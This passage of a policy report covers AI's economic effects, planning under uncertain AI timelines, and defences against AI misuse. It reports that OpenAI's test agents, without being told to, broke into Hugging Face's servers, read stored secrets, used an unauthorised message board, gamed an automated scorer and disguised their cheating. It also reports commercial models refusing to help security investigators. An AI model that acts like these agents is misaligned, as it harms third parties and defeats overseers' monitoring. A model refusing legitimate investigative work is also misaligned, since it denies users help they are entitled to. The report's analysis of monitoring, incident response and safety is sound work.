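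The share of these large organisations using AI agents beyond the pilot stage rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. But the share of respondents who said AI had contributed anything to operating profit stayed at about 37%. Eight in ten said AI had made them personally more productive, so either those gains are smaller than people think or companies are not turning them into profit.

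Only 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and called its value significant. Nearly three-quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned how they work, compared with a quarter of the others. This fits the history of electric motors. But this group had only 92 respondents, and companies that redesign their work may simply be better managed.

### Code written and software released

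The effects of AI should appear early in software, because models are unusually good at coding and developers adopted them quickly. Demirer and colleagues studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

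| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8× |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.3× |

Developers produced 17 times as many lines of code but released only 30% more software, because people still had to review the changes and decide what to release. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, at least on the larger of the study's four app marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't risen on any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them.

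Developers chose whether to use AI, so the comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment, although tests with non-AI tools suggest that the method works. The comparison also leaves out software that companies build for internal use. Other methods give smaller effects. *Who is using AI to code?*, whose results appear in *Data from* (2026), estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

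The results support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the stages of work done by people limit the gains from AI, but which stages need people can change. Autocomplete raised software releases by 10%, and agents that work alongside developers added another 20%. AI that could also test software and judge whether it was ready might raise releases much further.

### Employment

AI has so far cut fewer jobs than managers expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce over the next year. A year later, only 14% said it had. The share expecting cuts has nevertheless risen to 39%. If reported cuts fall short of expectations by the same proportion again, about 17% of respondents will report them in 2027.

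The number of programmers employed in the United States has kept growing since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, but much more slowly than before. Weakness in the industries that employ them doesn't explain the slowdown, so it seems specific to the occupation. AI is a plausible cause, though heavy hiring during the pandemic may also have contributed.

AI should affect young workers' employment first, because a firm can stop recruiting more easily than it can dismiss experienced staff. But a fall in hiring for any other reason also affects them first. Studies of similar data can therefore reach opposite conclusions, depending on which older workers or less exposed occupations they use for comparison. The evidence would be convincing if young people's employment fell relative to other workers' in many exposed occupations, including ones outside the technology industry, and fell most where employers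 use AI most.

### Evidence that would favour each account

The 2026 evidence fits the normal-technology view, but it does little to refute MacAskill and Moorhouse. The decade in which they expect a century of progress begins only after AI matches human researchers, and they allow for a lag of a few years before progress speeds up. If AI reached that level in 2030, that decade would run into the early 2040s. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect much of the change to come later than that. On either view, 2030 could look fairly ordinary outside AI and software.

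Repeating the GitHub study in 2028 could test the assumption the two accounts disagree on most. If releases had grown almost as much as code, and people were using the extra software, the human bottleneck would look temporary. If developers were writing far more code than in 2026 but still releasing only 30% to 50% more software than they would without AI, the case for slow diffusion would be stronger.

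Adoption figures are less useful for choosing between the accounts. Electricity also reached most firms eventually, so a Census figure of 60% in 2030 would be compatible with both. Profit is somewhat more informative. If models improved greatly by 2028 but the share of companies reporting a gain in profit were still about 37%, that would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's account.

Evidence for MacAskill and Moorhouse's view would have to include changes in the physical world, such as laboratories finishing experimental programmes in months instead of years, or robot production doubling more than once a year. Growth of 10% a year in a rich country that was not recovering from a slump would be hard to reconcile with the view that AI is a normal technology. A lack of such growth would be weaker evidence against their view, because GDP can miss rapid progress. Farming became much more productive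 in the twentieth century, yet it shrank to less than 1% of US GDP because people didn't want much more food.

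## How can a society prepare when the date is uncertain?

A government can decide whether to prepare for a transition without knowing when one will come. For each measure, it can compare the cost with the loss the measure would prevent, and work out how likely a transition must be to justify the cost. Many cheap measures are justified even at the probabilities sceptics accept. The comparison is less reliable when a measure would do harm if AI advances less than expected, and it can be misleading when the government could get better evidence by waiting.

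### A worked decision

Suppose a defence costs 1 unit and takes four years to build. If a government starts at the end of 2026, the defence is ready at the end of 2030. If the transition has come by then, the defence averts a loss of 20 units. If not, the government has spent 1 unit for nothing. When the chance of a transition by the end of 2030 is p, the average gain is

20p − 1

This is positive whenever p is above 1/20, or 5%.

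People who disagree about the date can therefore agree on the defence. A Metaculus forecaster who puts the chance at 25% expects a gain of 4 units, and someone who puts it at 10% expects a gain of 1. The choice is harder for the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, whose answers imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. That would mean 7% or 8% by the end of 2030 if the annual chance were constant, and less if it rises over time.

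The example simplifies in two ways. It counts a transition in 2028, when the defence is only half built, which makes sense only if most of the loss comes later. It also ignores transitions after 2030, although the defence might still help in 2035. If the government keeps the defence running until 2040 at 0.2 units a year, the total cost rises to 3 units and the break-even probability rises to 15%, but that is now the probability of a transition by 2040 rather than by 2030.

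### Where the calculation fails

Some measures do harm if the transition doesn't come. A government that expects AI to replace pharmacists might close most of their training places, and if AI disappoints, it will be short of pharmacists for years. If a measure does h units of harm when no transition comes, it pays only when

20p − 1 − h(1 − p) > 0

With 4 units of harm, the break-even probability is 21%, and with 10 units it is 37%. At those levels, the forecast matters again.

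The loss of 20 units is invented, and many real loss estimates will be little better. Raising it to 200 lowers the break-even probability to 0.5%, and a large enough imagined disaster can justify almost any expense. It is safer to start with a measure's cost and work out how much loss it must prevent. At a 10% chance of a transition, a measure that costs £100 million has to avert at least £1 billion of losses, or £2 billion if it has only an even chance of working. Officials may not know the true loss, but they can debate whether the measure would prevent that much. A measure that passes this test may still not be the best use of the money.

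Waiting can also be better than acting now, even when acting now is better than never acting. Suppose the government will know in a year whether the transition is coming, and that starting a year late reduces the averted loss from 20 units to 15. If the probability of the transition is p, building the defence now gains 20p − 1 units on average. Waiting gains 14p, because the government spends the 1 unit only if it needs the defence. Building now is better only if p is above about 17%. At 10%, building now gains 1 unit on average, while waiting gains 1.4.

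More generally, if a year's delay reduces protection by d units, the government should build now when p is above 1/(1 + d). If delay doesn't reduce protection, the government should always wait for the answer. If delay makes the defence almost useless, the threshold falls back to 5%. In practice, waiting is worth less than in this example, because no measurement due in 2027 is likely to settle the question completely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls the danger of waiting too long an "evidence dilemma", in which certainty arrives too late to be useful. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that much preparation costs little if it turns out to be unnecessary.

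### The UK's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives UK departments a common set of futures to test their plans against. The office made its first set in 2023 from five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gave 32 combinations. Its analysts removed the incoherent ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

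For the June 2026 set, the office updated those scenarios instead of repeating the vote. It added job losses as a sixth uncertainty, to separate how widely people use AI from what AI does to employment. It also replaced the two extremes with a scale from 1 to 5. The scores cover only outcomes the office considers plausible for 2030, so even a 1 for capability means AI substantially better than today's.

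| Scenario | Capability | Spread of access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

AI is weaker in Open Frontier than in Augmented Growth, but more people lose their jobs because firms use it to replace staff rather than help them. A planner who asked only how capable AI will be in 2030 would miss this.

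All five scenarios leave out any response by the UK government, so that departments can test their policies against them. This works for modest policies, but a policy large enough to change how firms use AI would change the scenario.

### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, studied only AI capability in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). The paper combines published research, interviews with nine specialists and extrapolated trends. It describes each trajectory with nine indicators, including language, creativity and physical manipulation, on which 5 means roughly human level. In late 2024 the best systems scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress accelerates, the best systems would reach 5 on seven indicators by 2030 and 4 on the two that concern robots.

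The paper also gives lengths for the software tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate in mid-2030. Hobbs and colleagues state the longer lengths in 24-hour days, and the table shows them in hours.

| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Task length in mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Levels off at twice the 2025 figure | 4 hours |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | About 48 hours |
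| Progress continues | Doubles every seven months | About 580 hours |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling is 10% quicker than the last | More than 730 hours |

The first row was out of date before the paper appeared in February 2026. Its evidence stops in October 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, had a time horizon of about five hours. Progress could still stall, but planners should now assume a stall at a higher level.

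The fastest trajectory depends heavily on how much quicker each doubling is than the last, a figure that Hobbs and colleagues call relatively arbitrary. AI would reach that level in 2027 if each doubling were 30% quicker, in 2034 if each were 3% quicker, and in 2037 if there were no speed-up.

### Planning without probabilities

Neither organisation says how likely the futures it describes are. Hobbs and colleagues report that the specialists mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but that all considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The UK office treats likelihood as outside its scope.

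Leaving out probabilities lets officials who disagree about AGI work from the same document, which doesn't become obsolete whenever a well-known forecaster moves a date by two years. It also discourages departments from planning only for the most likely future. Assigning probabilities to the UK scenarios would be hard in any case, because they overlap and the office expects the real future to mix elements of several.

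But planners can't set a budget this way. Suppose one measure is cheap and helps only in Take-Off, while another costs ten times as much and helps a little in every scenario. To choose between them, planners need some view of how likely Take-Off is. If they avoid the question, they may treat all five scenarios as equally likely, which gives Take-Off a 20% chance only because the office wrote five scenarios.

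Choosing which scenarios to use is also a judgement about likelihood. In a case study published by the Government Office for Science, the UK's health department assumed AI would become advanced and dropped both slow scenarios, reasoning that its main question was how to deploy and govern such AI. This is a sensible way to study the pressures advanced AI would create, but it can't show which health plans would fail if AI fell short of expectations.

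It is better to use both methods. The scenarios help officials judge what a measure would achieve in each future, and the break-even calculation shows how likely a future must be to justify the measure. A measure that costs 1 unit and averts 20 units of loss, but only in Take-Off, is worth having if Take-Off is more than 5% likely. Ministers can debate whether it is more easily than they can agree on a date for AGI.

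### One policy in four futures

Suppose the government plans a programme, funded from income tax, to retrain office workers who lose their jobs to AI. The second column below summarises the Government Office for Science's scenarios, and the third gives the likely results for the programme.

| Scenario | Jobs in 2030 | Result for the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Losses mostly affect junior, routine roles, and few new roles appear | A small programme is enough, but many graduates earn less than before |
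| Augmented Growth | Many new roles appear and unemployment stays stable | Courses in managing and checking AI lead to jobs |
| Transformation Economy | Unemployment reaches recession levels, and only half of displaced workers find new jobs | Courses for office work fail, and tax revenue falls as demand for places rises |
| Take-Off | Unemployment is higher still, while the economy grows fast | The money exists, but much more of it goes to owners of assets than to workers |

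The plan fails in the Transformation Economy scenario because it teaches the wrong skills and its funding shrinks when people most need it. The new jobs in that scenario involve manual work or human contact. The government could fix both problems without deciding which scenario is most likely, by choosing the courses shortly before they start and finding a source of money that depends less on wages. The ability to identify and enrol displaced workers quickly is useful in all four scenarios, so it is the part to build first.

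The UK office also suggests testing plans against shocks, including the failure of a policy that everyone expected to work. For this programme, the obvious shock is that by the time workers finish their courses, AI can already do the jobs they trained for.

### What can wait for better AI

If AI is about to become far more capable, it may be wasteful to spend years on a problem that AI could soon solve in weeks. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a problem can wait if it will still be solvable once highly capable, trustworthy AI exists. They recommend starting early if the problem will arise before such AI does, or if the chance to solve it will have passed by then.

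Their example of work that can wait is searching for drug candidates by hand. If AI will soon do this much faster, extra searching now helps only until then. Their clearest example of a problem that can't wait is a small group using AI to seize control of a country. The group could succeed with moderately capable AI, and would then control any more capable AI that came later.

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the United States and China promising to share the benefits, whichever of them builds it. A country might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything, but it has no reason to make the promise once it has won the race.

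One objection to the test is that people can't apply it without the forecast it seems to avoid. Stopping the search for drugs would deprive patients of a few years of new treatments if highly capable AI arrives in 2030, but two decades of them if it arrives in 2050. Drug trials also take years, so a candidate found today could reach patients sooner than one that AI finds in 2031. Work that would bring large benefits before AI arrives should continue unless AI is almost certain to arrive early.

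Acting early can also lock in mistakes. MacAskill and Moorhouse want countries to settle rules for outer space soon, partly because the last major treaty has lasted almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A bad treaty could last just as long. Early agreements on subjects that people barely understand should include a date for revising them. MacAskill and Moorhouse also acknowledge that the promise in the proposed bargain between the United States and China would be very hard to make credible.

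### Indicators and triggers

An indicator is a measurement that shows which future is approaching. A trigger is a level of that indicator, agreed in advance, at which a prepared response begins. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a trigger for the start of very rapid progress, the point at which AI has automated half the work of machine-learning researchers. Without an agreed level, each improvement may look too small to act on, and people will spend the time they have to respond arguing about whether anything has changed.

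The level that triggers a response has to be low enough to leave time to put the response in place. Suppose a government wants its response in place by the time AI has an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person a month (167 working hours). The table shows the time horizon at which the government would have to start work.

| Time needed for the response | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 4 months | Start at this horizon if it doubles every 7 months |
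|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 59 hours | 92 hours |
| 1 year | 21 hours | 51 hours |
| 2 years | 2.6 hours | 15.5 hours |
| 4 years | 2.4 minutes | 1.4 hours |

The best models had already reached about 3.1 hours in May 2026. By then it was too late to start a two-year response on the faster trend, and too late to start a four-year response on either trend. If the government waited for any trigger based on this measure, it could not have the four-year response ready in time. It would have to start that response on a forecast alone, or accept that it will arrive late.

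The measurement must also stay reliable up to the trigger level. A model with an 80% horizon of 21 hours would be well beyond what METR's older tasks could measure reliably. A plan needs a rule for this case, such as starting the response unless someone can show that the level has not been reached.

It also matters who does the measuring. Anthropic's own estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads is close to the indicator MacAskill and Moorhouse have in mind. But if crossing 50% brought new restrictions, Anthropic would have a reason to keep the figure below that. An outside body with access to the company's data would be more trustworthy.

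Unemployment is easier to measure independently, but it rises only after people have lost their jobs. In Transformation Economy, large and sudden job losses start in 2029, so a trigger based on unemployment would suit payments that can start within weeks but would come too late for a new training system. Vacancies for junior staff might give an earlier warning, but with more false alarms, which do less harm when the response is cheap and reversible.

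### Sorting preparations by lead time

Whether a preparation can wait for a trigger depends on its lead time, the time from deciding on it to having it work. The groups below are approximate.

| Lead time | Examples | When to start |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks or months | Payments through an existing system, moving staff between agencies, buying access to a new model | After a trigger |
| One to three years | A team of specialists, a new public computer system, a power plant that already has its permits | At an early trigger, or now if a late start would be costly |
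| Four years or more | Many treaties, new international bodies, the training of a profession | Now, if the measure pays at an accepted probability |

Governments tend to underestimate how long preparation takes. The UK's first AI scenarios, which needed no new laws or construction, date from 2023, but the Government Office for Science published them only in April 2025. Elections add delay too. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that terms of office usually last years, so many of the people who would handle a transition in 2030 will take office well before then.

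Planners can often split a slow measure into a cheap part that takes years and an expensive part that is quicker. Suppose the legal powers and design work for the defence cost 0.1 units and take three years, while construction costs 0.9 units and takes one. The government could do the legal and design work now and build only if a trigger fires. If the trigger is reliable and gives a year's warning, the break-even probability falls from 5% to about 0.5%. For the retraining programme, this would mean setting up the enrolment system now and paying for most of the places only when displaced workers need them.

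## What would protect people from dangerous uses and failures of AI?

Several fairly cheap measures would together make a disaster much less likely, though no single one would be enough. Screening DNA orders, repairing software and tightening security at AI companies all make attacks harder. Masks, cleaner air and faster vaccines limit the harm when an attack gets through, and they work just as well against a natural pandemic. Governments and companies have started many of these measures but finished few. They are least prepared for failures of AI itself. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took more than a week to find out.

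### How much AI helps an attacker

The evidence of danger is stronger for computing than for biology. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that frontier models completed about a tenth of apprentice-level hacking tasks around the start of 2024 and about half by late 2025. In the July incident, the agents went well beyond such tests by carrying out a real intrusion that nobody had told them to attempt.

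In biology, the one randomised trial found no clear effect from access to AI models. In 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks. About 5.2% of those who could use AI models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Only four or five people in each group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

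How long the result will hold depends on its cause. Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks* summarises a later analysis by SecureBio and RAND, which found that the models often gave the novices wrong advice. Developers can reduce such errors, whereas better models might have changed little if the only obstacle had been a lack of hands-on laboratory skill. The trial also used models that are now more than a year old. The biological threat remains unproven, but the trial can't show that today's models are safe.

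### Screening DNA orders

Turning a pathogen design into a real pathogen requires physical genetic material, which laboratories usually order from specialist companies. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and then fill, delay or reject the order. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, calls synthetic DNA the point in the chain where controls currently achieve most. In June, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed an open letter asking the United States to make screening compulsory, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

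Screening software costs little, and AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) lists three free tools. But companies that screen orders have to pay staff to investigate flagged ones, and they compete with companies that avoid this expense by not screening.

The United States issued a national DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers and report suspicious orders. New benchtop machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to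 five years.

The policy leaves large gaps. It doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, although two bills in Congress could extend screening to them. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology objects that the policy exempts sequences shorter than 50 nucleotides, and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many benchtop machines already in use. At least one free tool screens orders of 30 nucleotides, so the 50-nucleotide limit isn't technically necessary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must write the standards and test the screening systems, but it isn't guaranteed enough money to do so.

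Experts disagree about how much damage one careless supplier can do. ChinaTalk argues that a single supplier could defeat the whole system, while IFP thinks screening by roughly 80% of suppliers would meaningfully reduce the risk, provided outsiders can't tell which ones screen. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and catch 90% of dangerous orders. Someone who chose a supplier at random would be caught 72% of the time, but someone who knew which suppliers didn't screen could order from one of them and never be caught. The new US policy may make it harder to keep this secret, because buyers need to know which suppliers are certified.

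International coverage matters for the same reason. China has about 34% of the world's suppliers, so if none of them screened, screening could cover at most about 66% of suppliers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that foreign suppliers may adopt screening anyway to keep their access to the American market.

Even with free software, the policy has been slow. The executive order behind it dates from May 2025, but the rules don't take full effect until October 2027. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, write that AI agents may already make many screening methods inadequate unless those methods are updated further. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that promotes screening, but they say they would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well. They also know of nobody who works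 full-time on securing benchtop machines.

### Detecting and slowing an outbreak

Some pathogens will get past any screening system, and natural ones never encounter it. Four further measures would help against both.

Wastewater monitoring can reveal an outbreak before hospitals notice it. Most programmes test for known pathogens. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads all the genetic material in a sample, so software can flag an unfamiliar sequence that is becoming more common. If infections double every four days, a system ten times as sensitive gives about 13 days' extra warning. According to IFP, Simon Grimm, who proposed expanding this method, now works on it at the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a monitoring project.

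Respirators and cleaner air protect against almost any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified. Filters, better ventilation or ultraviolet lamps can clean the air in buildings. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others on average. If respirators prevent 60% of those infections and cleaner air prevents half of the rest, each person infects an average of 0.6 others and the outbreak shrinks.

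Scientists designed the first covid vaccines within days, but it took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to the first authorisation of an mRNA vaccine. Trials and manufacturing took most of those months, so AI that only speeds up vaccine design would save little time. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of 100 days. Meeting it would require factories and trial networks to be ready before an outbreak.

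The table gives the estimated cost of a modest version of each measure for a large country. The unit costs are assumed round numbers that show the scale of spending, and the lead times are approximate.

| Measure | Illustrative programme | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastewater sequencing | 100 sites at $10,000 a week each | $52 million a year | 1–2 years |
| Respirators | Reusable masks for 10 million essential workers at $30 each | $300 million | 1–2 years |
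| Cleaner air | Portable filters for 500,000 classrooms at $500 each | $250 million | 1–3 years |
| Faster vaccines | One factory kept ready for use | $100 million a year | 3 years or more |

The first year would cost about $700 million. Under the break-even rule for uncertain threats, a country that sees a 5% chance of a severe pandemic should pay this if the programme would avert at least $14 billion of losses if one occurred. The case doesn't depend on AI, so these defences are the easiest to justify to someone who finds AI-designed pathogens speculative. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and hospital readiness, and regards DNA screening as only one of many tools.

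### Repairing software before attackers find the flaws

AI can search a program for security flaws, suggest a repair and test whether the repair breaks anything. The people who maintain the program then have to approve the change, and its users have to install it. Faster searching helps only if these last steps also speed up. In July, OpenAI's agents gained control of one of its machines through a flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). That flaw needed only a prompt repair. Other parts of the intrusion relied on unreported flaws, which a better search might have found first.

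Rewriting old code in newer programming languages can remove many security flaws at once. Much critical software uses languages in which a small mistake can let an attacker read or change the computer's memory. Microsoft and Google have each traced about 70% of serious flaws in major products to such mistakes. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically, but rewriting by hand is so laborious that few organisations attempt it.

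IFP's *The Launch Sequence* is a collection of proposals for AI projects in science and security. *16 concrete ambitious AI project proposals* lists among them Operation Patchlight, which would give defenders better AI tools, and the Great Refactor, which would rewrite vital open-source code. Herbie Bradley, who wrote the Great Refactor proposal, has received grants to explore founding a non-profit, so that project is still at an early stage.

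The cost of rewriting and testing code with AI depends mainly on how much checking people have to do. If AI could do the work for $1 a line, 100 million lines would cost $100 million. If human review raised that to $10 a line, the same work would cost $1 billion. Review could also determine how long the work takes, since it already limits how much of their AI-written code GitHub developers release.

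AI that finds software flaws for defenders can find them for attackers too. But defenders can search their own code before a new model is widely available, and each repair protects everyone who installs it. A developer could therefore give maintainers of critical software access to a powerful model some months before releasing it. That head start helps only if it is long enough to repair the flaws and distribute the repairs. It would probably be too short for a hospital with equipment that nobody has updated in years.

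Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July attack, it first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse records of the attacker's actions. The models refused because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company switched to an open model on its own machines, which processed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need it. AI companies could also offer verified investigators models with fewer restrictions.

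### Protecting AI models from theft

A model's parameters, or weights, are stored in files that a thief can copy. Whoever steals them gets the model without paying to train it and can remove its safeguards. The files for Kimi K2.6, for example, take up 500 gigabytes and would fit on a portable drive.

One defence is to limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At 1 gigabyte a day, copying a model of that size would take about 500 days. Such a low limit would suit a research cluster better than one that serves millions of customers. Companies can also give fewer people access, use hardware that keeps the weights encrypted, and check staff for ties to foreign governments. *The Launch Sequence* includes a plan to reach security level 5, which is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Sella Nevo is working on it at RAND. New secure data centres take years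 to build, so this work should start early.

The July incident suggests that OpenAI was far from that standard. Its agents read 956 stored secrets in the company's own systems and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

Better security mainly delays the spread of dangerous AI abilities, because open models can catch up without any theft. OpenAI expects other models, including open ones, to reach similar hacking ability soon. A year's delay would still be valuable, but mainly if defenders used it to repair software.

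### What failed in the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The table combines the accounts of OpenAI, Axios and Hugging Face with the timeline in Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did or knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who later handled the problem did not know of the message board |
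| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5–8 July | OpenAI investigated an outage that the agents had caused | It made repairs and resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not know |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an unknown AI system | It asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led OpenAI to investigate | It discovered that its agents were responsible |
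| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | It had by then notified Hugging Face |

The agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face, which had less information about the attacker, detected the intrusion first.

Monitoring was the clearest failure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it has used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring, so their success on this incident may be weak evidence that they would catch a different one.

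The earlier alerts show that staff also need a rule for how to respond when an alert comes in. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That would probably have been quick enough in July, when the attack grew over hours and days. OpenAI wants shutdown to become fully automatic in severe cases, which would interrupt harmless work more often but wouldn't depend on the judgement of an engineer who may be tired.

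### Independent testing and incident reports

A test just before public release would have come too late, because OpenAI never intended to release the main model in the attack. Outside testers would need access before a company uses a powerful model widely on its own systems. Tests of hacking ability can themselves be dangerous, since developers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, so the test environment needs stronger isolation than an ordinary product does.

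An outside investigation can be done quickly by a few people. Platformer reports that two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research examined the incident over six days and produced a 91-page report. But their agreement with OpenAI had a narrow scope. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the team studied the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July, but not how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned repairs would work. A regulator would need to know about both to decide whether testing could safely resume.

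OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines laws in California, New York and Illinois that require AI companies to report "critical safety incidents". Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the incident also shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

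Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before the detailed findings appeared. Investigators later found that agents had tried to disguise their cheating, which strengthens the argument that deception occurred. But these attempts were mostly aimed at fooling the automatic scorer and rarely seemed aimed at deceiving people, so the legal position remains unclear.

A better rule would require companies to report any serious loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies systematically record incidents and let outside researchers investigate or review the worst ones. Reports that reveal unfixed flaws can help attackers, so a company could send a short confidential notice within days and publish the details after fixing the flaws. Companies could start within months, and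 the work would mainly require staff time.

### Emergency plans

An emergency plan should say who can stop a model, who warns the organisations it may attack, and who informs the public. In July OpenAI had the power to stop the tests but didn't know that its agents had attacked anyone. Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police but could not tell them which company was responsible. A public contact point with authority to question every major AI developer might have identified the company sooner, provided the developers' monitoring was good enough for them to answer.

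Exercises can be an inexpensive way to find such gaps, but they help only if someone acts on the results. In October 2016 the UK government rehearsed a severe flu pandemic in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that its plans and capability were not sufficient. Many of the weaknesses remained when Covid arrived a little over three years later. An AI exercise could start on a Friday evening with a company reporting an intrusion by an unknown AI agent, then test how long officials take to find the developer and get the model stopped. A named official should be responsible for fixing each failure by a set deadline.

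### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend, which would reduce the need to catch them misbehaving. OpenAI's investigation found specific problems for this research to solve. One is that the agents kept looking for ways to succeed when they should have stopped. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Another problem is that some models had received rewards during training for solutions they reached by cheating, which can teach a model to cheat again.

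OpenAI is now training models to stop when a task seems impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents. It is also building automatic graders that check both whether a model completed a task and how it did so. These changes are promising but hard to test, because a model may learn to satisfy the grader without becoming more trustworthy. Monitoring has a similar weakness if training teaches models to hide their reasoning.

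OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT can make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the test. However, if OpenAI then ran 100 times as many agents, it should expect about as many attacks as before. Companies can add monitors within weeks, but nobody knows how long it will take to develop training methods that are reliable enough for much larger numbers of agents. It makes sense to fund that research now and to limit agents' access until it succeeds.

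## What would protect incomes, jobs and public finances?

If AI takes over much of the work people now do for a living, governments will need a fast way to pay those who lose income and a source of revenue that depends less on wages. Better unemployment insurance is fairly cheap and could be ready within a few years. A public fund large enough to replace even a small part of people's wages would probably take decades to build. AI has so far cut fewer jobs than managers expected, so the cost of each measure if the disruption stayed small matters a great deal.

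### How lost wages strain households and governments

Most households pay their bills from wages, and taxes on wages fund much of government. In the 2024 financial year, individual income tax supplied about 49% of US federal revenue, payroll taxes 35% and corporate income tax 11%. Payroll taxes apply only to earnings from work. Individual income tax also applies to dividends, capital gains and the profits of many small firms, but most of the income it taxes is wages.

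If income shifts from wages to company profits, supporting households may strain public finances more than the loss of tax revenue. Suppose $1 trillion of US income, about 3% of the economy, makes that shift, and the government collects 28% of wages but only 15% of profits. Its revenue from that income falls by $130 billion, from $280 billion to $150 billion. That is less than 3% of federal revenue, but workers lose $720 billion in take-home pay. Replacing half of that pay would cost $360 billion, nearly three times the lost tax.

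Those tax rates are illustrative, and economic growth would raise tax revenue. Profits of about $1.9 trillion would bring in as much tax as the lost wages did. But since 2025 US companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new equipment at once, so a company that spends its profits on chips reports little taxable income. Payroll taxes also fund Social Security, the state pension, whose reserves are likely to run out in the early 2030s even without job losses from AI.

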